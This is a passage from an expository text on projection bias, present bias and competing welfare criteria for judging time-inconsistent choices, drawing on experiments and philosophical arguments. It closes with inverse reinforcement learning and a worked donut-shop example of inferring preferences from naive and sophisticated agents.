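Suppose a snack is worth 10 units to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and her α is 0.5. If she is hungry now and ordering for a time when she will be full, she predicts that the snack will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. She would give up 4 units for it, though it will be worth 2 when it arrives. If she is full now and ordering for a time when she will be hungry, she predicts 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If she then has to make a binding choice between the snack and a soup worth 8, she picks the soup and ends up with 2 units less than the snack would have given her. She would make both mistakes at any α above 0.25.

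In the second case, the choice she made calmly and in advance was the mistake. If she asks for the snack once she is hungry, a friend who holds her to the soup makes her worse off.

Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people do not notice their own projection bias. In their model, the full person expects to want the soup later, so she would not pay just to bind herself to it. But she would accept a binding order that came with a small discount. She might even pay for one if she had noticed that she always takes the snack when hungry and blamed this on a weak will. Some people learn a general rule, such as never to shop on an empty stomach, while still misjudging their tastes on each occasion.

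Using a single α for every state is a simplification. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that someone may be better at imagining thirst than cocaine addiction, and that a full person may predict hunger well although a hungry person cannot predict being full.

### Snacks and mugs

Read and van Leeuwen tested both directions in their experiment on advance and same-day snack choices, which involved 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The options were fruit or snacks such as crisps and chocolate bars. Half of the participants ordered just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. Within each group, half would receive the snack after lunch and half in the late afternoon.

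| When ordering | When receiving the snack | Unhealthy snack, ordered a week ahead | Unhealthy snack, chosen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

The last column follows from the share of each group who changed their minds. The advance orders fit projection bias closely. People ordered more unhealthy snacks for times when they expected to be hungry, so they understood the direction of the change. But full people ordering for a hungry time chose unhealthy snacks 22 percentage points less often than people who were hungry on both occasions, and hungry people ordering for a full time chose them 16 points more often than people who were full on both. The gap between people who were hungry both times and people who were full both times was 52 points, so by this rough measure the first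 group underestimated the change by 42% and the second by 31%.

The researchers used the time of day to vary hunger, but people are also more tired at five o'clock than after lunch, so tiredness may have affected their choices too. People who let tiredness influence an order for next week would still be projecting their current state onto the future.

People similarly misjudge the effect of owning something. In a 2000 experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had been given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. The researchers rewarded each group for accurately guessing the other's price. Sellers guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that sellers would ask for $4.39, so each guess was off by about 45% of the gap between the two actual prices. In a separate study, people who imagined owning a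 mug named a lower selling price than they did once they had it.

### Weather and shopping

Projection bias can be expensive when a purchase lasts for years. Suppose a convertible costs $6,000 more than an ordinary car and would give a buyer an average of $5 more enjoyment a day for 1,000 days. The extra enjoyment is worth $5,000, so the buyer should choose the ordinary car. But on a sunny day, the extra enjoyment feels like $9. With an α of 0.5, the buyer predicts an average halfway between $5 and $9, which comes to $7,000 in total, and buys the convertible. On a wet day, when the extra enjoyment feels like $1, the buyer would predict a total of only $3,000.

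In the model of Loewenstein and colleagues, someone with only one chance to buy is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. Someone who can come back on many days may buy a car they shouldn't because of one sunny afternoon, and selling a car is harder than buying one. Projection bias therefore leads people to buy too many durable goods on average.

*Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, an early version of a 2015 article by Busse and colleagues, looked for this effect in more than 40 million vehicle transactions and 4 million house purchases. The weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people bought a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car. Swimming pools and central air conditioning added more to the value of a house when buyers signed the contract in summer.

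With so many transactions, chance is an unlikely explanation. But some buyers may have already decided on a convertible and waited for a fine day to test one. Buchheim and Kolaska, who studied advance ticket orders for an outdoor cinema, discuss two other explanations. People may expect future weather to resemble today's, or today's weather may draw their attention to some features of a product and away from others. A buyer who expects too many sunny days is wrong about the weather, even if she knows exactly how much she enjoys driving with the roof open in the sun.

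Returned goods are better evidence of a mistake, because the customer reverses the decision. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) estimates that customers were 3.95% more likely to return a cold-weather item if the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F lower. If anything, someone who orders a coat on a freezing day should be less likely to return it, because they have more immediate use for it. The effect is small for such a large difference in temperature, but it supports the claim that current weather distorts what people expect to want.

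### An error of prediction or a difference in weight

Present bias can make a person act against her plan even if she predicts her future tastes perfectly. A person with projection bias gives each date its proper weight but mispredicts what she will feel. An accurate record of how much she enjoyed past snacks when hungry might correct her predictions, but it would not remove present bias.

The two biases can produce the same change of mind but warrant opposite advice. Suppose the snack is still worth 10 when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, but also does some harm later. The alternative is a harmless apple worth 6 in either state. She orders while full, with an α of 0.5, and may revise the order when hungry, with a β of 0.5.

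| | Snack does 5 units of harm | Snack does 3 units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the snack when ordering | 6 − 5 = 1, so she orders the apple | 6 − 3 = 3, so she orders the apple |
| Value of the snack as she weighs it on the day | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, so she takes the snack | 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, so she takes the snack |
| Actual value of the snack | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Better choice | Apple | Snack |

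Someone who saw only that she ordered the apple and later switched to the snack could not tell whether to hold her to the order. She should have kept the apple if the snack does 5 units of harm, but she was right to switch if it does 3, even though she gave the harm too little weight in both cases.

Read and van Leeuwen's experiment separates the biases because it varied appetite and delay independently. In the β-δ model, hunger today should not affect an order for next week, because β shrinks the value of both snacks equally. The effect of current hunger on advance orders is therefore evidence of projection bias. People who were hungry on both occasions could judge from their current appetite what they would want later, but their unhealthy choices still rose from 78% to 92%. Among those who were full both times, the share rose from 26% to 70%. Projection bias can't easily explain either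 increase. Read and van Leeuwen compare these participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, knowing how strong the craving is.

Across all four groups, being hungry when ordering raised the unhealthy share by 19 points, and choosing on the day instead of a week ahead raised it by just over 30. Strack and Taubinsky's objection about what people learn on the day makes the larger effect harder to interpret. The objection has less force against the effect of current hunger, because an office worker learns almost nothing new about next week's appetite from being hungry this afternoon.

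Asking people in advance about a future state does not separate the two biases. Ericson and Laibson suggest asking someone a nonbinding question about what she would like to choose on a later date if a particular situation arose. They define her preferences as inconsistent if she wants something different when the situation arises. But someone with projection bias who is full would also give the wrong answer to "What would you want if you were hungry?" A researcher needs to ask the question once while she is full and once while she is hungry, keeping the date of the meal the same.

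Broken plans are also a poor test of self-control problems, because projection bias can cause them too. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a stressed student who starts smoking and plans to quit at graduation, because she underestimates how addictive cigarettes are. By then she is addicted and keeps smoking. Saving plans can fail in the same way. As people get used to spending more, they value extra spending more than they expected to, so under plausible assumptions they spend more than they planned. Economists have often explained such shortfalls by self-control problems and naivete about them, but projection bias could contribute even in someone whose β is 1.

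Craving may involve both biases at once. In 2007, Badger and colleagues asked people taking buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid dependence, to put a cash value on an extra dose. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported that participants who were craving valued an immediate extra dose at $75. Badger and colleagues concluded that people with an addiction underestimate the effects of deprivation when they are not deprived.

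But deprivation also seems to change how people weigh time. Giordano, Bickel and colleagues (2002) found in *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin* that deprived outpatients discounted both delayed money and delayed heroin more steeply. A mistaken forecast about heroin would not by itself make people less patient about money, although they might also want money sooner to buy relief. So a person who commits herself while calm may misjudge how strong the craving will be but still be right that it will make her give too little weight to the future.

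### A gym experiment and its correction

Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, tried to measure both biases in one field experiment. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not exercise regularly, and analyzed data from 111 of them. Everyone could earn $25 for visiting the gym once in the first week. A randomly chosen group could then earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks. Both groups predicted their attendance for five later weeks, once before the paid month and once after it.

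If the paid month created a habit that people failed to foresee, the paid group should afterwards raise its forecasts relative to the other group's. If people are instead naive about their present bias, both groups should overestimate their attendance from the start.

Acland and Levy reported both patterns. After the payments stopped, the paid group made 0.188 more visits a week than the control group until the winter break. Between the two rounds, the control group lowered its forecasts for unrewarded weeks by 0.42 visits, while the paid group hardly changed its own. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the habit was worth $2.60 a visit and that people had expected it to be worth only $0.16, which implies an α of 0.94.

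März (2019) then showed in *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"* that Acland and Levy had misreported their estimates. The correct figures do not confirm that the payments created a habit, so participants were right not to expect one. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people fail to foresee habits, and the estimate of 0.94 should be disregarded.

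März's correction does not overturn the other main result, that both groups predicted roughly one to two more visits a week than they made. Acland and Levy attribute this overprediction to naivete about present bias, but they also suggest that participants may have begun the semester enthusiastic about exercise and assumed they would stay that way, which would again be projection bias.

### Changes that last

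Hunger recurs, so a person can repeatedly compare what she expected to feel with what she felt, but a serious illness may change her permanently. In a 1978 study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, non-patients predicted that life on long-term dialysis would have a quality of 0.39, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56.

The difference could change a treatment decision. Suppose an operation has an even chance of restoring perfect health or killing the patient, which makes it worth 0.5 on this scale. A healthy person who expects life on dialysis to be worth 0.39 would agree in advance to have the operation if she ever needed dialysis. But if she later rated her life on dialysis at 0.56, she would want to refuse the operation.

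The projection bias explanation for the gap is that healthy people know patients get used to dialysis but underestimate how much. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that more precise scales made the gap larger, which counts against the explanation that patients use the scale differently, perhaps because they compare themselves with other sick people. Encouraging healthy people to think more broadly lowered their estimates of patients' quality of life further, so the gap doesn't seem to arise because they think only about the illness and forget the rest of a patient's life. Encouraging them to think about adaptation could bring their estimates closer to the patients' ratings, which is good evidence that at least part of the gap comes from poor prediction.

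Researchers have also followed patients waiting for a kidney transplant, who predicted their quality of life a year later with and without one. Those who received a kidney later reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who did not reported a higher one. The first result makes it hard to argue that patients rate their lives highly only because they have forgotten how good health is, since these patients overestimated how good it would be. But they may have used the rating scale differently once they were well.

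Some studies have found that people expect to get used to noise but instead become more irritated by it over time. Loewenstein and colleagues name noise as the one case they know of that might contradict their claim that people foresee the direction in which their preferences will change.

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't resolve all of the disagreement about illness. A patient may give up old ambitions and come to care more about things she can still do. Her higher rating then reflects new standards as well as relief that dialysis is more bearable than she feared. In their model, Loewenstein and colleagues treat her utility in the later state as correct, so they count any lower prediction as an error. Someone who thinks her earlier standards were better could accept all the data and still reject that assumption. The patient's memory can't settle the matter because people partly reconstruct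 their past desires from their present ones, as Read and van Leeuwen note, and any judgment made in hindsight has the same problem.

Addiction makes the later judgment look less trustworthy. The student who became a smoker knows much more about craving at graduation than she did when she started, and she may now sincerely prefer to keep smoking. But she got both that knowledge and that preference from smoking. Even if she had correctly predicted how much she would want cigarettes, that would not have settled whether wanting them was a good reason to smoke.

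## Whether the long-run self should have authority

Anyone who sides with the addicted student's earlier plan to quit needs a reason to give it more authority than her present wish to keep smoking. Economists who study present bias often use the long-run criterion, which measures a person's welfare by her preferences with β set to 1.

The smoker with β = 0.5 gets 5 units of pleasure now from a cigarette that does 8 units of harm later. Tonight she values smoking it at 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. Yesterday, when both effects were still in the future, she valued it at 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5. The long-run criterion puts its value at 5 − 8 = −3. The last two values are both negative, so the criterion matches the choice she would make before any of the effects are immediate.

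O'Donoghue and Rabin favor this criterion. They concede that economists have not agreed on a welfare criterion, but predict that this one will come to look like the best single choice. Ericson and Laibson are more cautious. They prefer the term "present focus" because "bias" implies that the behavior is a mistake, and they list the choice of criterion among the field's open questions.

### Choosing from a distance

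One argument for the long-run criterion is that people judge better when temptation is far away. The day before, the smoker has no craving, so she can weigh the pleasure and the harm on equal terms.

But as Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, people may understand their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, use this idea to reinterpret the β-δ model. Perhaps people are happiest living in the moment and overintellectualize when they plan ahead, in which case tonight's choice is sound and yesterday's is distorted. Both interpretations fit exactly the same behavior, so we can't tell which is right from any record of the smoker's choices.

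When the smoker gave her cigarettes to a friend, she was choosing which of her choices should count, but that doesn't settle the matter. Bernheim and Rangel argue that people have to make this kind of choice in advance too, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as the original plan. It can't independently settle whether the plan or the craving should count, and asking her whether that choice should count only raises the same question again. Handing over the packet shows that she held her morning view firmly enough to act on it, which is less than step 3 of the argument from commitment requires.

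A defender of the plan can answer that many smokers have been through dozens of such evenings. Someone who has quit and relapsed five times knows a good deal about cravings, even when she isn't having one. This is a good reason to trust her plan, but it comes from her experience and not from her distance from the cigarette, so it doesn't apply to the resolution of a teenager who has that distance but has never smoked.

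### Counting selves

Another argument for the long-run self is that its preference is the more frequent one. On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the smoker wants Thursday to be free of cigarettes, and she disagrees only on Thursday evening. Bernheim and Rangel find two problems with siding with the more frequent preference. First, the result depends on what one counts. Counting dates favors the plan, but counting the decisions people actually face may favor the choice made in the moment, since most people decide what to have for lunch at lunchtime. Second, a person may judge best in an unusual situation, for example if it is the only time anyone has explained the options clearly.

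Agreement among the earlier selves is also weak evidence because none of them has to resist the craving. If six colleagues vote that the seventh should work over the holiday, their majority is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair. And if the smoker learns nothing new between Monday and Tuesday, her Tuesday opinion adds no evidence to her Monday one.

Later selves have a stronger claim to a say because they live with the harm and have been through the experience. In a 1984 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked women at several points about pain relief in childbirth. A month before the birth they tended to prefer avoiding anesthesia, during active labor they shifted toward wanting it, and a month after the birth they again preferred to avoid it. Ignorance of labor pain cannot explain the last preference, but fading memory might, and by then the women no longer had any pain to bear.

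Economists can require unanimity among a person's selves instead of counting votes. Under the Pareto criterion, one plan is better than another only if no self ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Suppose someone with a β of 0.9 faces the chore that costs 100 in the first week and 673 in the last. In the first week she would rather bear 100 now than 673 later, which she weighs as 606. All her later selves would rather find the chore already done. The Pareto criterion and the long-run criterion therefore agree that she should do it immediately, and O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the two criteria often agree. They disagree about tonight's cigarette, because the Pareto criterion lets the self who wants to smoke it veto abstaining.

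Economists who use the Pareto criterion usually assume that each self cares only about the present and the future. Bernheim and Rangel show that this assumption has an odd consequence, which is that no alternative is better by this criterion than a plan to save everything for the last day of life, even for someone without present bias. The self who lives on that day would object to any change. The assumption is also impossible to test, because nobody can choose what they consumed in the past. Bernheim and Taubinsky say that few economists now use this approach.

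### When a choice counts as a mistake

People often call their own lapses mistakes, and a friend who prevents a mistake seems to be helping. Bernheim and Taubinsky set two conditions for calling a choice mistaken:

- The person would choose differently from the same options if someone presented them differently, or if the menu changed.
- In making the choice, she misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information she had. In the situation where she would choose differently, she does not misunderstand them.

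Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. An observer can dismiss that choice without knowing anything about the visitor's deeper values.

Weakness of will does not meet these conditions on its own. Someone who objects to another person's choice may think that the person misunderstood her options or their consequences, failed to pursue her own aims, or had the wrong aims. Bernheim and Taubinsky dismiss choices for either kind of misunderstanding, but never because they disagree with the person's aims. Calling weakness of will a failure to pursue one's own aims assumes that the smoker still aims to abstain in the evening. If her aim has changed, the objection is to the aim. A smoker who knows exactly what the cigarette will do to her and wants it anyway has not made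 a mistake in Bernheim and Taubinsky's sense.

The conditions of a choice can be a reason to distrust either the long-run self or the short-run self. When someone who is full orders soup for a time when she will be hungry, projection bias can make the advance order the mistake. For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel instead dismiss choices made in the moment near familiar drug cues, because drugs distort the brain's forecasts of reward.

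For ordinary temptation, the main question is whether a craving changes what a person notices or what she cares about. Bernheim and Rangel treat failures of attention and memory as misunderstandings. A smoker's evening choice is suspect if the smell of smoke drives every thought of illness from her mind, but not if she is clearly thinking about illness when she lights up. What she says at that moment is therefore better evidence than her remorse the next morning, when she has already had the pleasure and still faces the harm.

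### Keeping only the rankings that no choice contradicts

If no misunderstanding explains why a person's choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel propose keeping both choices as evidence and accepting the ambiguity. Under their rule, option x is better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available in a situation that counts as evidence of her welfare. They prove that this rule ranks more pairs of options than any other rule that never overrules a choice.

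With ordinary present bias, the rule often gives no ranking. In Bernheim and Taubinsky's example, Norma prefers salad when she thinks about lunch in advance but pizza at lunchtime, so the rule ranks neither meal above the other. It can rank them if one comes with enough money. Suppose she needs at least 50 cents to choose the salad at lunchtime and at least 75 cents to choose the pizza in advance. Under the rule, she is then better off with salad and 50 cents than with pizza alone, and better off with pizza and 75 cents than with salad alone. With smaller amounts, her choices still conflict.

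The ambiguity grows when a decision has several stages. The sophisticated cinemagoer with β = 0.5 uses her only coupon on a film worth 3 in week 1 because she knows she would never hold out for the one worth 13 in week 4. She chose the worse film when the better one was available, so the rule cannot rank the better film higher. Bernheim and Rangel's general result for the β-δ model implies that, if no other week brings her anything, the week 4 film would have to be worth more than 24 for the rule to rank it higher, because its value must still exceed 3 after being halved for each of the three weeks of waiting (24 × 0.5³ = 3). They acknowledge that their rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

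They also consider a stricter version that ignores staged decisions and counts only those that settle everything at once. This helps the cinemagoer, who would choose the film worth 13 if she could bind herself in week 1. When someone spreads a sum of money over her lifetime, only the plan she would choose at the very beginning passes the test. If the first period is short, that plan is close to the best one by the long-run criterion. But the first self prevails because later selves cannot change what has already happened, not because she is wiser. The test does not resolve the case of tonight's cigarette, because the smoker can settle it in a single decision either in the morning or in the evening.

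In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim says he no longer agrees with everything he wrote on the subject with Rangel. The central difficulty is still that respecting every informed choice leaves the friend with no instructions, while ignoring some requires a reason the choices do not provide.

### The inner rational agent

Some critics doubt that there is a true ranking to recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that treating inconsistent choices as errors and reconstructing what the person would have preferred without them assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists study the shell in detail, they say, but do not explain how the agent inside comes to have consistent preferences.

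People put a higher value on a coffee mug once they own it. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether owners price the mug too high or non-owners price it too low.

Infante and colleagues also discuss Thaler and Sunstein's standard, which counts decisions as bad if people would not have made them with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. An observer can check whether someone had the relevant information without judging whether she should prefer an apple or a chocolate bar, but to check whether she had complete self-control, the observer must already know which desire should control the other. Infante and colleagues compare this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be acting in the child's interest, but the child's wish for chocolate is not a mistake.

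They accept that some errors are uncontroversial. If several energy companies sell exactly the same product, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has presumably made a mistake. That judgment is easy because everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing, but there is no such agreement about cigarettes or chocolate.

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a similar objection to the long-run criterion in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). People who are impatient about today and patient about next month could become consistent by acting more patiently or by planning less patiently, and the inconsistency doesn't show which of the two needs correcting. A defender of the criterion might point out that people pay for devices to restrain their impulses but seldom for devices to restrain their plans. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smoker with a cigarette in her hand can overrule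 her plan not to smoke by lighting it, without any device.

Other replies try to do without the inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality makes sense of reconstructed preferences without an inner agent. This answers the psychological objection but not Rizzo and Whitman's, because the smoker's attitudes would fit together equally well if she gave up her plan. Bernheim and Taubinsky avoid the inner agent by relying only on choices that people would make when they understand their options. As the pizza example shows, this approach leaves some questions with no answer.

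Accepting reconstructed preferences does not commit anyone to enforcing them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman endorses them as a way to measure welfare but has serious reservations about using nudges to promote them. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) later acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticized.

### What an earlier decision can demand

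Philosophers have asked more directly why a decision made this morning should have any claim on a person tonight. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster describes self-binding as a form of imperfect rationality. Ulysses needed the ropes because he was not perfectly rational, but he knew his weakness and planned around it. This account fits Ulysses well because the song would have lured him to his death, but it fits less well when both selves know the facts and disagree about what matters. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster added that people who write constitutions often bind others more than themselves, and one could say the same of a morning self who leaves all the effort to the evening self.

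Schelling described the smoker as something like two people who take turns in command, and offered no general rule for siding with the one who plans. He also pointed out that the law does not enforce promises to oneself, because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case that avoids this difficulty by involving a second person. A young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe that her promise still binds her to the young man and that the older man cannot release her from it.

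Parfit also argues that we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. He imagines a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may cause him great suffering fifty years later. On Parfit's view, the boy's imprudence is a moral failing. This gives the smoker a reason to abstain even if her morning self is no more rational than her evening self. But it also protects her evening self, since a planner could not justify great misery tonight for a small benefit later.

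Parfit gives less weight to past desires that a person has simply lost. Someone who wanted to be a poet when young, and no longer does, seems to have little reason to write poems now. Parfit's treatment of earlier and later selves as if they were different people is also most convincing over decades, and it is hard to accept for the smoker, whose preferences change within hours.

Brian Hedden goes further in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), arguing that what it is rational for someone to do now depends only on her present state of mind. An earlier decision can give her evidence, much as a friend's advice can, but it has no authority of its own. On his view, a smoker who remembers and understands her reasons for quitting but no longer finds them strong enough is not irrational to smoke, though it was also rational for her to hand over the packet that morning. Critics object that someone who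 reasons this way may make a series of sensible choices and end up with a result she dislikes at every stage. Hedden accepts that this can happen, but denies that it shows she was irrational at any particular moment.

Richard Holton and Michael Bratman think that an earlier decision can do more than provide evidence of what a person endorses. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Holton describes a resolution as an intention formed partly to withstand desires the person expects to have later. Temptation often changes people's judgment as well as their desires. If the smoker reconsiders her resolution at nine in the evening with a packet in front of her, she will probably conclude that one cigarette is fine. Holton argues that it can therefore be rational for her to remind herself of the resolution without reconsidering it. She should still reconsider if something relevant changes, as a runner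 should if she hurts her ankle. The argument is less helpful for someone who has already reconsidered and changed her mind.

Bratman (1998), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, argues that whether a person has reason to keep to a plan depends partly on how they will feel about it afterwards. A pianist enjoys wine with dinner but plays worse after drinking it. Each evening he decides in advance to refuse the wine, then is tempted at dinner. If he would later be glad to have kept to his plan, and would regret having dropped it, he has a reason to keep to it now. Under this condition, not every silly intention is binding. Suppose a billionaire pays someone to form the intention tonight to drink a mildly unpleasant toxin tomorrow. Once she has the money, she will not regret leaving the toxin alone, so her intention gives her no reason to drink it.

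### Regretting too much restraint

Bratman's condition is attractive because it gives neither the planner nor the tempted self final authority. But it relies on later regret, and people's regrets depend on when they look back.

Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, argue that people increasingly regret choosing virtue over pleasure as time passes. "Hyperopia" is their term for excessive farsightedness. In an earlier version of the article, they describe asking 63 airport travelers and park visitors to recall a choice between work and pleasure, made either the previous week or at least five years before. Participants rated their regret from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot).

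| What they chose | Regret if the choice was last week | Regret if it was at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

When the choices were older, those who had chosen pleasure felt less guilt, while those who had chosen work felt more strongly that they had missed out. Keinan and Kivetz found a similar pattern among 69 students, who regretted not working, studying or saving more during the previous week's winter break but regretted not enjoying themselves more during the previous year's. Twenty-four alumni had even stronger regrets about too much self-control during their winter breaks 40 years earlier.

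The groups were small, and the work-or-pleasure study compared different people remembering different choices. People may more easily recall a party they missed five years ago if it turned out to be a good one. The benefits of old work, such as a degree, are also easy to take for granted. Keinan and Kivetz accept that longtime smokers and people deep in debt are likely to regret their indulgence, so the findings do little to justify smoking a cigarette tonight. But they do show that appealing to a person's later gratitude can support either restraint or indulgence, depending on how much time has passed.

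The same is true of anticipated regret. Keinan and Kivetz's *Remedying Hyperopia* reports two field experiments in which thinking about long-term regret led shoppers to spend more and to buy pleasurable products instead of practical ones. A helper who asks people to take the longest possible view should not assume they will choose restraint.

In *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020) reply on behalf of the long-run self. They define a failure of self-control as a choice that violates a person's long-term goals and that she expects to regret, whether or not it is pleasurable. They cite Loewenstein's view that workaholism and excessive frugality can be self-control problems too. On this account, someone who never takes a vacation may be acting against her long-run self.

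This is a good defense of the long-run criterion, which favors the vacation whenever its total value is higher, so an observer cannot identify the long-run preference by picking the stricter of two choices. Haws and Poynor (2008), in *Seize the Day! Encouraging Indulgence for the Hyperopic Consumer*, found that an aversion to indulgence is distinct from high self-control. Present bias also cannot explain why someone would turn down too many pleasures, since a β below 1 makes immediate pleasures more attractive.

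### Where the positions agree and where they divide

The positions mostly agree when one self has misunderstood something. Hardly anyone would defend the choice of a visitor who steps in front of a bus after looking the wrong way. A naif who puts off a chore for 21 weeks misjudges what she will do next week, so Bernheim and Taubinsky's conditions allow an observer to dismiss her decision to wait. The long-run and Pareto criteria both favor doing the chore at once. The positions can also agree in favor of the later self. If the person who ordered soup while full would get more from the snack now that she is hungry, the long-run criterion favors the snack, and Holton's account allows her to change her mind.

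These views disagree about the smoker who understands the harm but, for one evening, cares less about it. Under the long-run criterion, she should abstain. Bratman and Holton can agree if she will be glad she kept her resolution or has good reason not to reconsider it. Bernheim and Rangel's rule and the Pareto criterion do not rank her options. Hedden would let her smoke if her present desires favor it, and Infante and colleagues would question whether she has a true preference to discover.

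The division is different when someone's values change permanently. The long-run criterion corrects the weight a person gives to the present but takes her feelings about each outcome as given. It therefore gives no basis for choosing between the young Russian's ideals and the older man's, or between a healthy person's view of dialysis and a patient's. In Parfit's example, the wife's promise gives the earlier self some authority, while Hedden says the man should act on his current values.

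A promise may also matter more to the friend with the cigarettes than any theory of welfare. If she promised that morning to keep the packet whatever happened, she has a reason to refuse that does not depend on which self is wiser. The smoker can reply that the promise was made to her and that she now releases her friend from it. If the Russian tried to release his wife in the same way, she could answer that the man she promised no longer exists, but the friend can hardly say that about someone she spoke to ten hours ago.

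## Inferring preferences from time-inconsistent behavior

The friend with the cigarettes can ask questions and remember a promise, but a program that recommends articles or plans a route often has only a record of what someone did, and must estimate from it what she wants. Computer scientists have developed inverse reinforcement learning for this purpose. It looks for the reward function, which gives each outcome a number, that best explains the person's behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the program searches for the behavior that earns the most reward.

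Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines goals by having them observe an expert. Engineers have since used the method to help guide self-driving cars in places where nobody has shown the cars how to drive.

One common version has three steps:

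1. List the reward functions the person might have, and give each a prior probability.
2. Choose a model of how people act, which says how likely each action would be under each reward function.
3. Observe what the person does, then use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the reward functions that made those actions likely.

For someone whose plans and actions conflict, most of the difficulty lies in the second step.

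### Why lapses are not random noise

The usual model of choice assumes that people pick the best option most of the time and otherwise make random errors. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(αU), where U is the action's expected utility and α measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. A person chooses at random when α is 0 and almost always takes the best option when α is very large.

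Suppose a smoker smokes on 29 evenings out of 30. Under this model, e^(αD) must equal 29, where D is how much better smoking is for her than abstaining. D is therefore 3.4/α. This is positive for any α, because random errors can never make the worse of two options the more frequent choice. An analyst who assumes that she makes more errors, and so lowers α, must conclude that she likes smoking even more.

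An analyst who assumes consistent preferences would conclude that a daily smoker values smoking, but she may be present-biased (β = 0.5) and give her packet away every morning. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a daily smoker who wishes to quit to show that a model can predict behavior well and still fail to identify what a person values. More data would not help, since each further cigarette would make the analyst more confident that she values smoking.

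### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues modeled people's errors using time inconsistency rather than random error alone. Their simulated people walk around a grid of streets looking for lunch. They choose with some noise and discount future utility hyperbolically, multiplying utility that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd).

A simulated person has to predict her later steps to decide where to step next. The naive and sophisticated versions differ only in the delay they use for that prediction. The naive version assumes her future self will still discount each outcome by its distance from the present moment. The sophisticated version resets the delay to zero at each future step, so she correctly predicts how she will discount outcomes when she gets there.

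In the main example, two identical donut shops and a vegetarian cafe are open. The shorter route to the cafe passes the second donut shop. The numbers below, including k = 1, are invented. A donut gives 10 units of utility on arrival and takes away 8 one step later, while the cafe meal gives 10 units one step after arrival.

| Option | Value at the start | Value after three steps on the short route |
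|---|---|---|
| Nearest donut shop, 3 steps away | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 | |
| Second donut shop, 4 steps away | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 | 10/2 − 8/3 = 2.33 |
| Cafe by the short route, 6 steps away | 10/8 = 1.25 | 10/5 = 2.00 |
| Cafe by the long route, 8 steps away | 10/10 = 1.00 | |

Alice, who is naive, sets out for the cafe by the short route. Three steps later she is next to the second donut shop, and she goes in. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees that the short route would end in a donut, which is worth only 0.67 to her at the start, so she takes the long route. If there were no long route, she would go straight to the nearest donut shop. If the cafe meal were worth 12, she could take the short route, because she would resist the donuts (12/5 = 2.40).

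Alice's path is informative because someone who had wanted donuts all along would probably have stopped at the nearest shop. Suppose an observer initially thinks two explanations are equally likely (these probabilities are also invented).

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of Alice's path | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers donuts, chooses noisily | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
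| Prefers the cafe, naive | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The path is unlikely under either explanation, but five times more likely under the second. The observer therefore concludes that Alice probably prefers the cafe, even though she ate a donut.

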